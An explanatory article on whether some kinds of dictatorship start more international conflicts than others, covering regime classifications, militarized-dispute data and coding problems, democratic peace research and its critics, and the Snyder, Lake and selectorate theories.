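# Which kinds of dictatorship start wars: regime type and international aggression

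## Kinds of dictatorship and how conflicts are counted

Political scientists have long compared the foreign policies of democracies and dictatorships. Since the 1990s, some have also studied whether certain kinds of dictatorship threaten or attack other states more often than others. The leading answer is that regimes run by one unchecked leader start more conflicts than regimes whose senior officials can remove the leader. That answer depends on how researchers classify dictatorships and what they count as starting a conflict, and they have disagreed about both.

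Uganda under Idi Amin and Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) show how much dictatorships can differ. Amin, an army officer, took power in a coup in 1971. His troops clashed with Tanzania's that same year, his aircraft bombed Tanzanian towns in 1972, and he invaded the country in 1978. In *Putin's Peers*, the political scientist H. E. Goemans traces the invasion to trouble inside Amin's own army. Amin had begun to purge his inner circle, and two regiments revolted after his vice president had a suspicious car accident. The surviving rebels fled into Tanzania, and Amin sent soldiers after them. The PRI and its forerunners governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000. During that time Mexico sent forces into combat abroad only once, when a fighter squadron flew against the Japanese in the last months of the Second World War. From 1934 on, each Mexican president also left office after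 a single six-year term, while nobody in Uganda could have made Amin leave on a schedule.

Two countries are too few to show whether the form of dictatorship matters, because their circumstances also differed. Mexico bordered the United States, which left it little room for military aggression, and Uganda's former president was living in exile in neighbouring Tanzania. Researchers therefore need to compare many regimes, and they need a rule for classifying them.

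### Sorting dictatorships

Most of these studies started from a classification that Barbara Geddes developed to explain why dictatorships break down. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) sorts 163 dictatorships from 94 countries by who controls access to office and who controls policy. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule and has some influence on policy. Argentina from 1976 to 1983 is an example, because its senior officers never completely lost the power to choose the president. In a single-party regime, one party dominates both office and policy, though other parties may exist and even compete. Mexico is an example. In a personalist regime, both depend on the discretion of one leader. He may be an officer or have founded a party, but neither the army nor the party can make decisions independently of him.

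Classifying a regime therefore requires judgment about who holds power in practice. Juan Perón's regime in Argentina counts as personalist even though he had a party, because he kept a near monopoly over policy and appointments. Personalist regimes seldom begin that way. They usually emerge from a struggle among the people who seized power together, and the winner is not always the one the others feared. Chile's officers let Augusto Pinochet lead their junta in 1973 because he had seniority, respected rules and seemed too wooden to become a dictator. Geddes put his regime, like Suharto's in Indonesia, in an intermediate category because one man had gathered most of the power but the army kept some autonomy.

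A later scheme splits the personalist group in two. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks classifies dictatorships by whether insiders can punish or remove the leader and whether the rulers are civilians or soldiers. She separates soldiers from civilians because she expects officers to be readier than civilian officials to see force as a good option. Of the four resulting types, she found that party-run civilian regimes were the least inclined to start conflicts.

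| | Civilian rulers | Military rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can remove the leader | Machine: the Soviet Union after Stalin | Junta: Argentina, 1976–1983 |
| Insiders cannot reliably remove him | Boss: Iraq under Saddam Hussein | Strongman: Uganda under Amin |

Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet party leadership voted him out in 1964, and he retired on a pension. Argentina's junta overthrew its own president, Roberto Viola, in 1981. *The Politics of Dictatorship* (Frantz and Ezrow 2011) reports that the junta's members objected to his talks with union leaders and to the civilians in his cabinet. Saddam Hussein counts as a boss because he rose through the Baath Party and had no career as an officer, though he later gave himself a military rank. Amin, by contrast, was a career soldier.

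Coups do topple personalist leaders, even though the insiders around them cannot reliably remove them. By Goemans's count, coups removed 40 percent of the personalist dictators who lost office. The figure for military dictators is about 32 percent, and it would be lower without coups by officers against other officers. But a personalist leader has no body of colleagues that can meet and agree to dismiss him. Frantz and Ezrow explain this difference between regimes by two resources: membership in a common organisation, which lets insiders act together, and command of troops, which lets them use force. Junta members have both, party officials have only the organisation, and the men around a personalist leader often have neither, because he picks them himself and they compete for his favour.

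Monarchies don't fit well into these categories. Geddes left them out of her data, and later versions give them a category of their own. Researchers can still use the two questions to classify monarchies case by case. Senior princes in Saudi Arabia deposed King Saud in 1964, much as a politburo might have done, whereas the last shah of Iran answered to no such family council and ruled more like a boss. A study that puts all monarchies in one residual group therefore mixes rulers who answer to a family council with rulers who don't.

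Stalin and Mao are hard to classify for a different reason. Each led a well-organised communist party but came to dominate it so thoroughly that colleagues risked their lives by opposing him. Geddes gives a regime one label for its whole existence, and where a regime changed over time she goes by the later period, usually the more stable one. She therefore labels the Soviet Union and communist China single-party regimes throughout. Researchers who score each leader or year separately can class Stalin and Mao as bosses and their successors as heads of machines. China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and its border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969 therefore count towards the record of party rule under Geddes's method, but towards that of one-man rule under the other.

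### Disputes, wars and the first move

Most of this research draws its conflicts from one family of data, the militarized interstate disputes (MIDs) listed by the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort that has collected figures on war for decades. A MID is a case in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against the government, forces, property or territory of another. The project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers 1816 to 2014. Coders assemble each dispute from smaller incidents. Two incidents belong to the same dispute if they share participants, location and at least one issue, and are no more than six months apart (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019, *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*).

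Militarized interstate disputes (MIDs) range from border alerts to the Second World War. In February 1994, for example, Hungary put its border guards on alert because it feared a reprisal from Yugoslavia over an expected Western bombing campaign. The episode counts as a MID even though Yugoslavia did nothing. Coders record how far each dispute went, from threat through display and use of force to war, but many studies measure only whether a dispute began, so they count the Hungarian alert the same as an invasion. Researchers accept this because wars are too rare to support fine comparisons among kinds of dictatorship. Findings about MIDs are therefore mostly about threats, alerts, seizures and skirmishes.

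The Correlates of War Project usually defines a war as sustained combat between the armed forces of two or more states that kills at least 1,000 people in battle. Maoz and colleagues treat every war as a militarized interstate dispute (MID) that crossed this threshold. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Standard lists include the Falklands War of 1982, although by most counts about 900 servicemen died in it. The project's *Typology of war v4* also separates wars between states from civil wars and from wars that a state fights against a nonstate entity outside its borders. Studies of interstate conflict leave out the last two, so they do not count a dictator's war against rebels at home, even if it kills tens of thousands of them.

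The initiator of a dispute is the first state to threaten, display or use force, which is not necessarily the state that wanted to change the existing order. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and so initiated that dispute, but it had taken no military action against the United States. Maoz and colleagues therefore name the United States as initiator of the American-Iraqi dispute, because it moved first by sending forces to the Saudi-Iraqi border, even though it wanted to restore the order Iraq had just overturned. A government content with the existing order may also mobilise first out of fear, and one that wants a neighbour's territory may prefer to wait for a provocation. Coders record separately which side sought change, so a study can use both measures.

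Sometimes nobody knows who fired first. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller 2023), which accompanies a rival dataset, calls such an event a clash and reserves the word "attack" for cases with a clear initiator. The dataset lists the initiator as "Side A", but in a dispute that began with a clash, Side A is the state with the lower country number. Uganda's number is 500 and Tanzania's is 510, so a researcher who assumed that Side A was always the initiator would blame Uganda for every dispute between the two that began with a clash.

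Gibler and Miller built their list out of frustration with the original. They report thousands of errors in it, including 19 disputes for which no source survives, and say the project's hosts admit that the data before 2002 are full of mistakes but will not fix them. Random errors would mostly blur the differences between regimes, but errors related to regime type could create false ones. Gibler and Miller complain that coders have accepted propaganda as evidence of military action. If personalist regimes produce more propaganda than party regimes, they would look more aggressive for that reason alone.

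They also discard a measure that many scholars have used to test whether a leader's threats are believable: whether the target responded with military action. How a dispute is coded on this measure can depend on the available records. Suppose one state ambushes another's patrol and the patrol shoots back. If coders know who sprang the ambush, they record one attack and no response. If they don't know, they record a clash, and the dispute counts as reciprocated by default.

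### From disputes to comparisons

To compare regimes, researchers need to record years without disputes as well as years with them. The usual unit is the directed dyad-year, which records whether state A started a dispute with state B in a given year. Uganda and Tanzania have two observations for 1978. With Uganda as the possible initiator and Tanzania as the possible target, the outcome is 1, because Amin invaded. With the roles reversed, the outcome is 0. It is still 0 for 1979, even though Tanzanian troops marched on Kampala that year and drove Amin out, because their advance continued a dispute that Uganda had begun. Researchers also record other factors that might matter, such as the regime type of both states, their relative power, the distance between their capitals and any alliance. With 150 states, there are 150 × 149, or 22,350, observations per year, and the outcome is 0 in nearly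 all of them.

About 85 percent of MIDs have one state on each side and convert easily into pairs of states. The rest are harder because three states against two, for example, give six possible pairs, some of which may never have exchanged even a threat. For years many researchers used a computer program that paired every state on one side with every state on the other. For the Gulf War, that procedure codes Jordan as an initiator of disputes with the United States, Britain and France, although Jordan took no military action and those three threatened it. Maoz and colleagues checked the pairs by hand. Their list agreed with one widely used computer extraction on only 68.7 percent of cases, and with another on 58.2 percent.

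Such differences can change conclusions. In the hand-checked data, disputes between two democracies were significantly less likely to grow into war than other disputes. This effect disappeared in both computer-made versions, mainly because they included Second World War pairings, such as Finland and Canada, that Maoz and colleagues exclude as invalid.

The same data can be used to test two kinds of claim. A monadic claim is about how a state behaves towards all others, such as that strongmen start more disputes than machines do, whoever the target is. A dyadic claim is about a particular pair of states, such as that two machines rarely fight each other. Either can be true without the other. Machines might leave one another alone but attack everyone else, in which case they would look peaceful in a dyadic analysis and belligerent in a monadic one.

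Many studies report their comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, have each lived under both personalist and machine rule. Norland has a disputed border, and Sudland is an island.

| | Disputes started under personalist rule | Disputes started under machine rule |
|---|---|---|
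| Norland | 80 in 800 dyad-years | 20 in 200 dyad-years |
| Sudland | 2 in 200 dyad-years | 8 in 800 dyad-years |
| Both | 82 in 1,000 dyad-years | 28 in 1,000 dyad-years |

In the bottom row, the odds of a dispute are 82 to 918 (about 0.089) under personalist rule and 28 to 972 (about 0.029) under machine rule. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.1, where 1 would mean no difference. The yearly risk, however, is only about five percentage points higher under personalist rule, at 8.2 percent compared with 2.8 percent. Real disputes are much rarer than these invented ones, so an equally large odds ratio can go with a tiny change in risk.

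Each country started disputes at the same rate under both kinds of regime, Norland in 10 percent of its dyad-years and Sudland in 1 percent. The ratio of 3.1 arises only because Norland, with its bad border, happened to have personalist rulers for longer. Researchers can correct for this with fixed effects, which give each country (or each pair of countries) its own baseline and compare it only with itself at other times. Here, that lowers the odds ratio to 1.

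Goemans used country fixed effects for this reason and still found that personalist dictators became involved in conflict more often than hybrid regimes did. But involvement includes being attacked, so his result is only indirect evidence about who starts conflicts. With fixed effects, a country that kept the same kind of regime throughout provides no information about the effect of changing it, and a country that never started a dispute drops out of the analysis. Fixed effects also don't remove the influence of anything that changes over time. If Norland's neighbour turned hostile in the same year that a strongman seized power, a researcher who relied on fixed effects alone would wrongly attribute the effect of the neighbour's hostility to the strongman.

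## Democracies compared with all other states, from 1795

Research on which governments start wars began with democracies. The argument behind it comes from *Perpetual Peace* (1795), in which the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that people will hesitate to start a war if their consent is required, because they must fight it, pay for it out of their own property, repair the damage and live with the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his possession, Kant wrote, gives up nothing, not even his banquets or his hunting, and can go to war for trivial reasons. Kant therefore wanted every state to have a republican constitution, by which he meant a government that represents its citizens and separates making laws from carrying them out.

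Kant's argument applies whoever the enemy is. A farmer whose son dies in a war against another republic has lost as much as one whose son dies fighting a king. The argument therefore supports the monadic claim that republics should start fewer wars against every kind of state. Researchers later found strong evidence for a narrower claim, that democracies fight fairly often but hardly ever against each other.

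### Peace between democracies

Dean Babst proposed in 1964 that elected governments do not fight one another. *Does Democracy Cause Peace?* (Ray 1998) suggests that few people would know of his work if Melvin Small and J. David Singer had not tried to discredit it in 1976. They compared the length and bloodiness of wars that involved democracies with those of wars between autocracies. But they had no way to compare how often the two kinds of state went to war, which was the point at issue.

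Doyle (1983), in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs*, compared a list of liberal regimes with a list of international wars from 1816 to 1980. He defined a liberal regime by private property and markets, civil rights, independence, and a representative legislature with a real say in policy, and he counted three in the eighteenth century and 49 after 1945. Liberal states had fought many wars against other kinds of state, but Doyle found none between two securely established liberal states.

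Some cases are doubtful. Peru and Ecuador fought each other, though within three years of becoming liberal. Lebanon seems to have sent jets into Israel in 1967 and then stayed out of the war. Germany in 1914 is a harder case, because all its adult men could vote for parliament and it still went to war with Britain and France. Doyle puts Germany outside the liberal group because the Kaiser and the army controlled foreign policy with little interference from parliament. That judgment is defensible, but counting Germany as liberal would make the First World War an exception. Doyle also leaves out covert operations, such as the American campaign against the elected government of Chile.

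The absence of wars between liberal states could also be partly luck. War between any two states in a given year is unlikely, and for most of this period there were few liberal states. Maoz and Russett (1993), in *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986*, therefore studied militarized disputes, which are much more common. They kept only pairs of states that bordered each other, directly or through colonies, or that included a major power. These pairs made up about 12 percent of all dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) but had 74 percent of the disputes. That left 36,162 dyad-years, of which 714 had a dispute.

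Maoz and Russett found that the more democratic both states in a pair were, the less likely they were to have a dispute, after controlling for wealth, economic growth, alliances, borders and relative power. On a second, shorter list of international crises, the result held when they divided states into democracies and non-democracies, but not when they used a graded score. No two democracies in their data fought a war with each other.

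In *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998) later used data from 1950 to 1985 to estimate the yearly risk of a dispute between two neighbours. The risk was 9.3 percent for an otherwise average pair and 6.1 percent if both were fully democratic. If one was fully democratic and the other fully authoritarian, it was 13.9 percent, higher than for two autocracies.

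Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, studied nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. They focus on the less democratic state in each pair because they assume that the less constrained government is more likely to break the peace. When that state's democracy score was one standard deviation higher, the yearly risk of a dispute was 33 percent lower. Kant had also hoped that trade and a federation of states would bring peace, so they tested modern versions of both. Heavy mutual dependence on trade was associated with a 43 percent lower risk, and shared membership of many international organisations with a 24 percent lower risk. With all three together, the risk was 71 percent lower.

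The political scientist Jack Levy wrote in 1989 that the absence of war between democracies comes "as close as anything we have to an empirical law". A 2014 review by Håvard Hegre concluded that the lower risk of conflict between democracies still held up. Scientific American's *Perpetual Peace* (2014) cites both.

### Democracies against everyone else

The monadic claim, that democracies are more peaceful overall, has less support. Maoz and Russett began from the observation that democracies were about as prone to conflict overall as other states. Quackenbush and Rudy (2009), in *Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace*, likewise describe the finding that democracies regularly fight non-democracies as one of the two cornerstones of the literature.

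Equal rates of involvement do not mean, however, that democracies and dictatorships start disputes equally often. If there were ten democracies and ten dictatorships, and every dispute were between a democracy and a dictatorship, both groups would have the same rate of involvement even if dictatorships started nine disputes out of ten.

Studies of which state moved first report more favorable results for democracies. *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace, 1918-88* (Rousseau, Gelpi and colleagues, 1996) analyzed individual states and controlled for whether each was satisfied with the existing order. Once a crisis had begun, the effect of democracy was mainly dyadic, meaning that a democracy's readiness to use violence first depended on whether its opponent was also a democracy. But the study found a strong monadic effect on whether crises arose. Boehmer's *A Re-assessment of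 Liberal Pacifism at the Monadic Level of Analysis* (2008) used data from 1884 to 1999 and found more generally that democracies were less likely than other states to initiate militarized conflicts with anyone.

Monadic evidence, which compares individual states, is more useful for learning which governments start wars than dyadic evidence, which compares pairs of states. The peace between democracies is a dyadic finding, so it cannot show whether accountability makes a democracy slower to attack a state of another kind. On balance, the monadic evidence suggests that democracies start somewhat fewer conflicts than other states, but researchers agree on this far less than on the peace between democracies.

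### Norms, accountability and signals

A good explanation has to cover both why democracies rarely fight each other and why they do fight other states. Maoz and Russett set out two explanations. In the normative account, politicians in a democracy learn to compromise, because the loser of an election survives and may win the next one. They bring this habit to foreign policy and expect it from other democracies. When they face a dictatorship, they fear that it will exploit their moderation, so they adopt its rougher methods.

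The structural account is closer to Kant's. A democratic leader has to persuade the public, the legislature and important interest groups before going to war, which takes time. When two democracies quarrel, both move slowly, so diplomats can look for a settlement. A dictator needs the support of far fewer people and can mobilise quickly. This creates an emergency for a democratic opponent, whose leaders can then cut short the usual debate.

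Explanations based on norms and on constraints both predict peace between two typical democracies, so Maoz and Russett looked for pairs on which the two disagreed. They measured norms by how long a regime had lasted, how many political executions it carried out and how much domestic conflict it had. They measured constraints by the limits on the chief executive. Pairs with few executions but weak constraints had disputes in 2.27 percent of years, compared with 5.71 percent for pairs with strong constraints but many executions. Across 30 such comparisons, norms predicted disputes significantly better in 16 and constraints did in one.

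This evidence for norms is weaker than it looks, because a dictatorship that has lasted for decades scores well on durability whatever its leaders believe about compromise. Maoz and Russett admit that they measured the age of institutions more directly than the norms behind them. Their results show that pairs of stable, internally peaceful states have fewer disputes, but a habit of compromise may not be the reason.

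In 1998, Kenneth Schultz offered an explanation based on information. A government knows how willing it is to fight, but its rival does not. Because governments have good reason to bluff, the rival may mistake a serious threat for a bluff, and war can follow. In a democracy, the opposition's behaviour gives the rival another clue. Opposition politicians want to replace the government, so if they publicly support its threat, the rival has more reason to believe it. If they object, the threat looks weaker. In *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace* (2005), Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke stress that this is only a tendency. Some governments bluff with the opposition's support, and others carry out threats that the opposition condemned.

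Signalling should also help a democracy avoid war with a dictatorship, so it does not by itself explain why peace is so much stronger between two democracies.

### The critics and their replies

Sebastian Rosato disputed all of these explanations in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003). He argued that democracies often break their own norms abroad, as in their colonial wars, that their leaders do not reliably lose office for losing a war, and that their noisy politics can confuse an opponent. His example was the crisis before the Six-Day War of 1967, when Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could find support for whatever he already believed about Israel's intentions.

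Slantchev and colleagues reply that counterexamples cannot refute a claim about probabilities. They add that Rosato's example fits the theory, because if clear signals prevent wars, the crises that end in war should be the ones in which signalling failed. That is a fair answer to Rosato, but to show that the theory is right, researchers would also have to check whether signalling worked better in crises that ended peacefully.

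The dispute over leaders who lose wars involves a similar problem. Rosato found only four democratic leaders in the data who had lost a war. They lost office at a high rate, but he considered four cases too few to prove anything. Slantchev and colleagues see the small number itself as evidence, because democratic leaders who expect voters to punish defeat will avoid wars they might lose, and so few of them will be among the losers. But there would also be few losers if democracies were simply richer and better armed than their opponents.

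Rosato attributes the peace between democracies to American power, exercised mainly through NATO. Slantchev and colleagues answer that adding shared NATO membership to the usual statistical models leaves the effect of democracy unchanged. They also point out that Austria and Switzerland kept the peace without belonging to NATO, and that Greece and Turkey clashed although both were members. In *No Rest for the Democratic Peace* (2005), Kinsella objects that much of Rosato's criticism misses the theory's dyadic logic. The theory is about relations between two democracies, so a democracy's brutality towards a non-democracy does not contradict it. In *Explaining the Democratic Peace* (2005), Rosato maintains that his critics have not cast serious doubt on his argument.

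Other critics accept that democracies have kept the peace with each other but explain it differently. Joanne Gowa argued that democracies got along after 1945 because the Soviet Union was a common enemy. This is a serious problem for the studies of 1946 to 1986 and 1950 to 1985, whose data come entirely from the Cold War. Both studies controlled for alliances, including indirect ones through the United States, but a treaty is only a rough measure of shared interests. Oneal and Russett therefore extended their data back to 1885 and forward to 1992, and in *The Kantian Peace* (1999, reprinted 2015) they report that the benefits of democracy and trade began many decades before the Cold War and continued after it. There is little evidence from the earliest years, since Doyle counted only 13 liberal regimes in the second half of the nineteenth century.

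Erik Gartzke also studied shared interests. In *Preferences and the Democratic Peace* (2000), he measured how similarly governments voted in the United Nations General Assembly and found that this similarity accounted for much of the lack of disputes between democracies. Oneal and Russett replied that democracy itself makes governments vote alike. If they are right, holding votes constant removes part of democracy's effect on disputes from the estimate.

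Gartzke (2007) attributed the democratic peace to capitalism. He argued that conquest brings little gain when wealth comes from skills and capital rather than land, and that a government in an open financial market can show resolve without fighting, by making threats that scare off investors and so hurt its own economy. Oneal and Russett still find an effect of democracy when they hold trade constant, but trade is not the same as open capital markets. In *The Democratic Peace* (2013), Dafoe, Oneal and Russett re-examined several statistical challenges and concluded that the critics' results depended on questionable coding and choices of method, and that the democratic peace survived once these were corrected.

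Douglas Gibler, who later helped compile the rival list of disputes, argued that peace comes before democracy. A state with a contested border needs a large army and tends to concentrate power, and the army sometimes seizes control. When neighbours settle their borders, they have less to fight about and democracy is more likely. If he is right, settled borders produce both peace and democracy, and democracy itself has no effect on peace.

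Researchers cannot assign governments to countries at random, so they can never rule out a hidden cause of this kind, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the whole correlation. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (Imai and Lo, 2021) does this with reasoning from the early debate about smoking. In the 1950s, some scientists suspected that an inherited trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole difference.

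Imai and Lo estimate that a hidden cause could explain away the peace between democracies only if it were 47 times more prevalent among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. By their measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. They conclude that critics would need a far more powerful hidden cause than any proposed so far, including settled borders. But the estimate covers only pairs of democracies, so it doesn't support the claim that democracies start fewer conflicts with non-democracies.

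### Voters who punish retreat

Kant expected citizens to restrain their leaders from going to war. But voters may also push leaders toward war, because they can punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. A dictator who answers to nobody risks less by backing down.

Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco estimated these costs in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018). According to Caltech, where Gibilisco taught, they built a mathematical model of how countries start disputes and fitted it to conflicts among 125 countries between 1993 and 2007. Audience costs were highest in democracies with a strong free press. They were much lower in democracies facing a rival that could destroy them, such as South Korea, perhaps because voters there care more about survival than saving face.

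Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then used the model to examine what would happen if a country's audience costs rose. A leader who cannot easily back down may avoid starting a dispute. But threats also become more tempting, because an opponent who knows the leader cannot easily back down may prefer to give way. Overall, higher audience costs made a country more likely to start a conflict. When both sides had high costs, they tended to avoid disputes with each other but found it harder to end those that began.

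This does not directly contradict Boehmer's finding that democracies start fewer conflicts. Boehmer compared the records of political systems that differ in many ways, while Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco changed a single feature in a model. Voters' anger at retreat could make democracies more aggressive, but their dislike of casualties could reduce aggression by more.

They also estimated that, among dictatorships, audience costs were higher in those with a legal way to remove the leader. China was one of these until it abolished presidential term limits in 2018. If higher audience costs encourage aggression, a machine could be more dangerous than a boss, but most later studies of dictatorships found the opposite.

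### All dictatorships in one group

Most of the research on the democratic peace could not have tested that possibility, because it treated dictatorships as a single group. When Maoz and Russett divided states into two classes, they counted every state below their threshold for democracy as a non-democracy, including unstable governments that mixed democratic and authoritarian features. Their graded score combined elections, political competition and checks on the leader, so two dictatorships could get similar scores for different reasons. Russett and colleagues noted that autocracies "come in diverse ideological and institutional forms", but only to explain why autocracies might not join the same international organisations.

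An average for all dictatorships can hide large differences between them. Suppose democracies start a dispute in 2 percent of dyad-years, machines in 1 percent and bosses in 5 percent. If machines and bosses account for equal numbers of dyad-years, the average for dictatorships is 3 percent. Comparing only the averages would make democracies look more peaceful than dictatorships, even though machines start disputes less often than democracies do. Kant's description of a ruler who owns the state and risks nothing fits the bosses, but not a party secretary whose colleagues can dismiss him after a lost war.

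Maoz and Russett had some of the information needed to separate such cases. Their scale of constraints ran from unchecked one-man rule to governments that needed many others to agree, and a few non-democracies scored fairly high, most clearly Jordan under King Hussein in the 1950s. But they combined the scores of both states in each pair and recorded only whether the pair had a dispute. Their results therefore could not show whether a dictator who faced constraints at home was less likely to start a dispute.

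## First theories and tests by type of dictatorship, 1991 to 2006

Jack Snyder in 1991 and David Lake in 1992 published reasons why dictatorships might differ in aggression, about ten years before anyone compared the types statistically. Selectorate theory, which has had more influence on the statistical work, followed in book form in 2003. In all three theories, rulers expand when someone else bears the burden, but the theories differ on whether a party dictatorship is safer than a dictatorship run by one man.

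### Coalitions that trade favours

In *Myths of Empire*, Snyder asked why industrial powers so often kept expanding after expansion had stopped benefiting them. Conquests eventually frighten other states into allying against the conqueror, and the territory left to conquer is worth less and costs more to govern. Leaders who keep expanding justify it with what Snyder calls myths. According to Wikisum's *Snyder*, a student summary of the book, they claim that one loss will lead to many others, that whoever strikes first has a large advantage, and that enemies will give in to threats.

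Snyder traces these myths to logrolling, in which groups support each other's projects in return for support for their own. Suppose three groups each want a project that is worth 10 to them and costs the country 30. Each group pays a tenth of national costs. If all three projects go ahead, each group gains 10 and pays 9, so the bargain is worth making for them. But the country spends 90 on projects worth 30, and people outside the coalition pay 63 of the 90.

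Germany before 1914 is Snyder's best-known case. Landowners wanted grain tariffs, which antagonised Russia. Heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and the army wanted an offensive war plan against France. Together these policies made enemies of all three countries, without any group having to want that result. The coalition also had to sell its programme to the public, and politicians who had preached the myths for years found it hard to abandon them.

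A unified leadership has less reason to make such bargains, because it bears more of the country's losses. If a party committee bore half of the country's costs, it would gain 10 and lose 15 from each of the three projects, so it would reject them all. Snyder thought the Soviet leadership after Stalin could correct itself in this way, at least sometimes. A single dictator also has a stake in the whole country, but if he comes to believe the myths himself, nobody can overrule him. The theory therefore implies that machines should be less aggressive than bosses.

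Snyder's evidence comes from the histories of Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. He could develop a theory from five countries, but they are too few to test it, especially when the historian must also judge how unified each leadership was. An anonymous reviewer on Wikisum also doubts Snyder's claim that overexpansion is more common than underexpansion. The claim would be hard to check, because conquests that would have been profitable but were never attempted leave little trace.

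### Rulers who keep the gains

Lake treats the state as a business that sells protection. People pay taxes and receive security in return, but the state has no competitor within its borders, so it can charge more than the protection costs. Economists call the surplus a rent. A ruler can collect more rent when it is harder for people to watch him, replace him or leave the country. Voters can do these things fairly easily, whereas subjects of a dictatorship may risk their lives by trying.

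Lake expects dictatorships to expand more than democracies do, because a dictator can profit from a war that loses money overall. Conquest gives him more people to tax. It can also leave his subjects with fewer places to flee to, and the enemies it creates make them more willing to pay for protection. Suppose a province costs 100 to conquer and yields 40 in revenue. Citizens who pay for the war and share the revenue lose 60, while a ruler who keeps all the revenue and pays only 10 of the cost gains 30. Lake also expects dictatorships to lose wars more often, because democracies can devote more resources to their defence and tend to join forces against an expansionist dictatorship.

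James Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) reaches a similar result from the assumption that democracies are committed not to exploit the people they conquer. If citizens must share political rights and public services with the conquered, they have little to gain from conquest. Two democracies then have no reason to fight and little reason to arm against each other. The assumption fits some democracies badly. Britain and France, for example, held elections at home while they ruled millions of colonial subjects who could not vote.

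Lake's theory does not clearly predict that machines will be more peaceful than bosses. It links aggression to society's lack of control over the state, and society doesn't control the state in a party dictatorship either. Senior party officials may be able to dismiss their leader, but if they share the revenue from a conquered province, they have much the same reason as a boss to want it. They would restrain their leader only if they expected the war to hurt them too, by damaging the economy or provoking a revolt that removed the whole party from power.

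### Supporters who stay after a defeat

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. A leader can spend money on public goods, such as security, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards that go only to the coalition. Buying loyalty with private rewards costs far more when the coalition has a million members than when it has a hundred.

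Suppose two leaders each have $1 billion a year to spend on their supporters. Both start a war that goes badly and will consume half the money for as long as they stay in power. In each country, a challenger promises to end the war, but he will choose his own coalition from the selectorate, so the current leader's supporters may lose their places.

| | Small coalition | Large coalition |
|---|---|---|
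| Selectorate | 10,000 | 2 million |
| Winning coalition | 100 | 1 million |
| Payment to each supporter before the war | $10 million | $1,000 |
| Payment to each supporter during the war | $5 million | $500 |
| Chance of a place in the challenger's coalition | 1% | 50% |
| Average payment to expect from the challenger | $100,000 | $500 |

A supporter in the small coalition would be foolish to desert, because he gets fifty times as much from the failed leader as he can expect from the challenger. In the large coalition the two payments are equal, so the harm the war does to the whole country is enough to make a supporter switch.

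The same arithmetic applies to how hard each leader fights. Another $100 million for the army costs each insider in the small coalition $1 million, but it costs each supporter in the large one only $100. If victory is worth $200 to every citizen, supporters in the large coalition will want the money spent and those in the small one won't. Under selectorate theory, leaders with small coalitions should therefore take more risks abroad but put less into winning. Their weaker effort should also make them more tempting to attack.

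Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, illustrate the difference with Anthony Eden and Saddam Hussein. Eden resigned as British prime minister after the Suez crisis of 1956, having served less than two years. Saddam had ruled for more than a decade when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. He lost the war but stayed in power because his core supporters remained loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed.

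Whether this applies to machines and bosses depends on the size of their coalitions. A party leader may need a few hundred officials, while a boss may need only his relatives and the commanders of his guard. But Knowt's study notes, *Dictatorships and International Conflict*, include the objection that coalition size may not vary systematically across types of dictatorship. *Strongmen and Straw Men* also disputes the idea that insiders in a small coalition cannot hold a leader to account for his foreign policy.

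### How time in office changes the risk

Saddam's long rule matters in the newer version of the theory. Valenzuela Correa and Smith assume that a new leader doesn't know which supporters she likes and trusts. She learns gradually and replaces those she distrusts. At first every supporter has reason to fear being replaced, so promises of future rewards do little to make them loyal. Once she has removed most of the people she distrusts, the rest can count on keeping their places, and they become more loyal.

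Let *a* be the winning coalition's share of the selectorate and *q* the chance that she identifies a distrusted supporter in any one round. After *t* rounds, the chance that a supporter keeps his place is:

ρ = [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)^(*t*+1)] / [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)^*t*]

The model also gives the share of the budget she will spend on a conflict. If the selectorate has size 1 and a unit of public goods costs 1, that share is *a* / (2*a* + ρ²). The table shows the results when *q* is one half.

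| | New leader | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of 10% of the selectorate: chance of keeping a place | 55% | 99.6% |
| Share of budget spent on the conflict | 20% | 8% |
| Coalition of 80% of the selectorate: chance of keeping a place | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Share of budget spent on the conflict | 33% | 31% |

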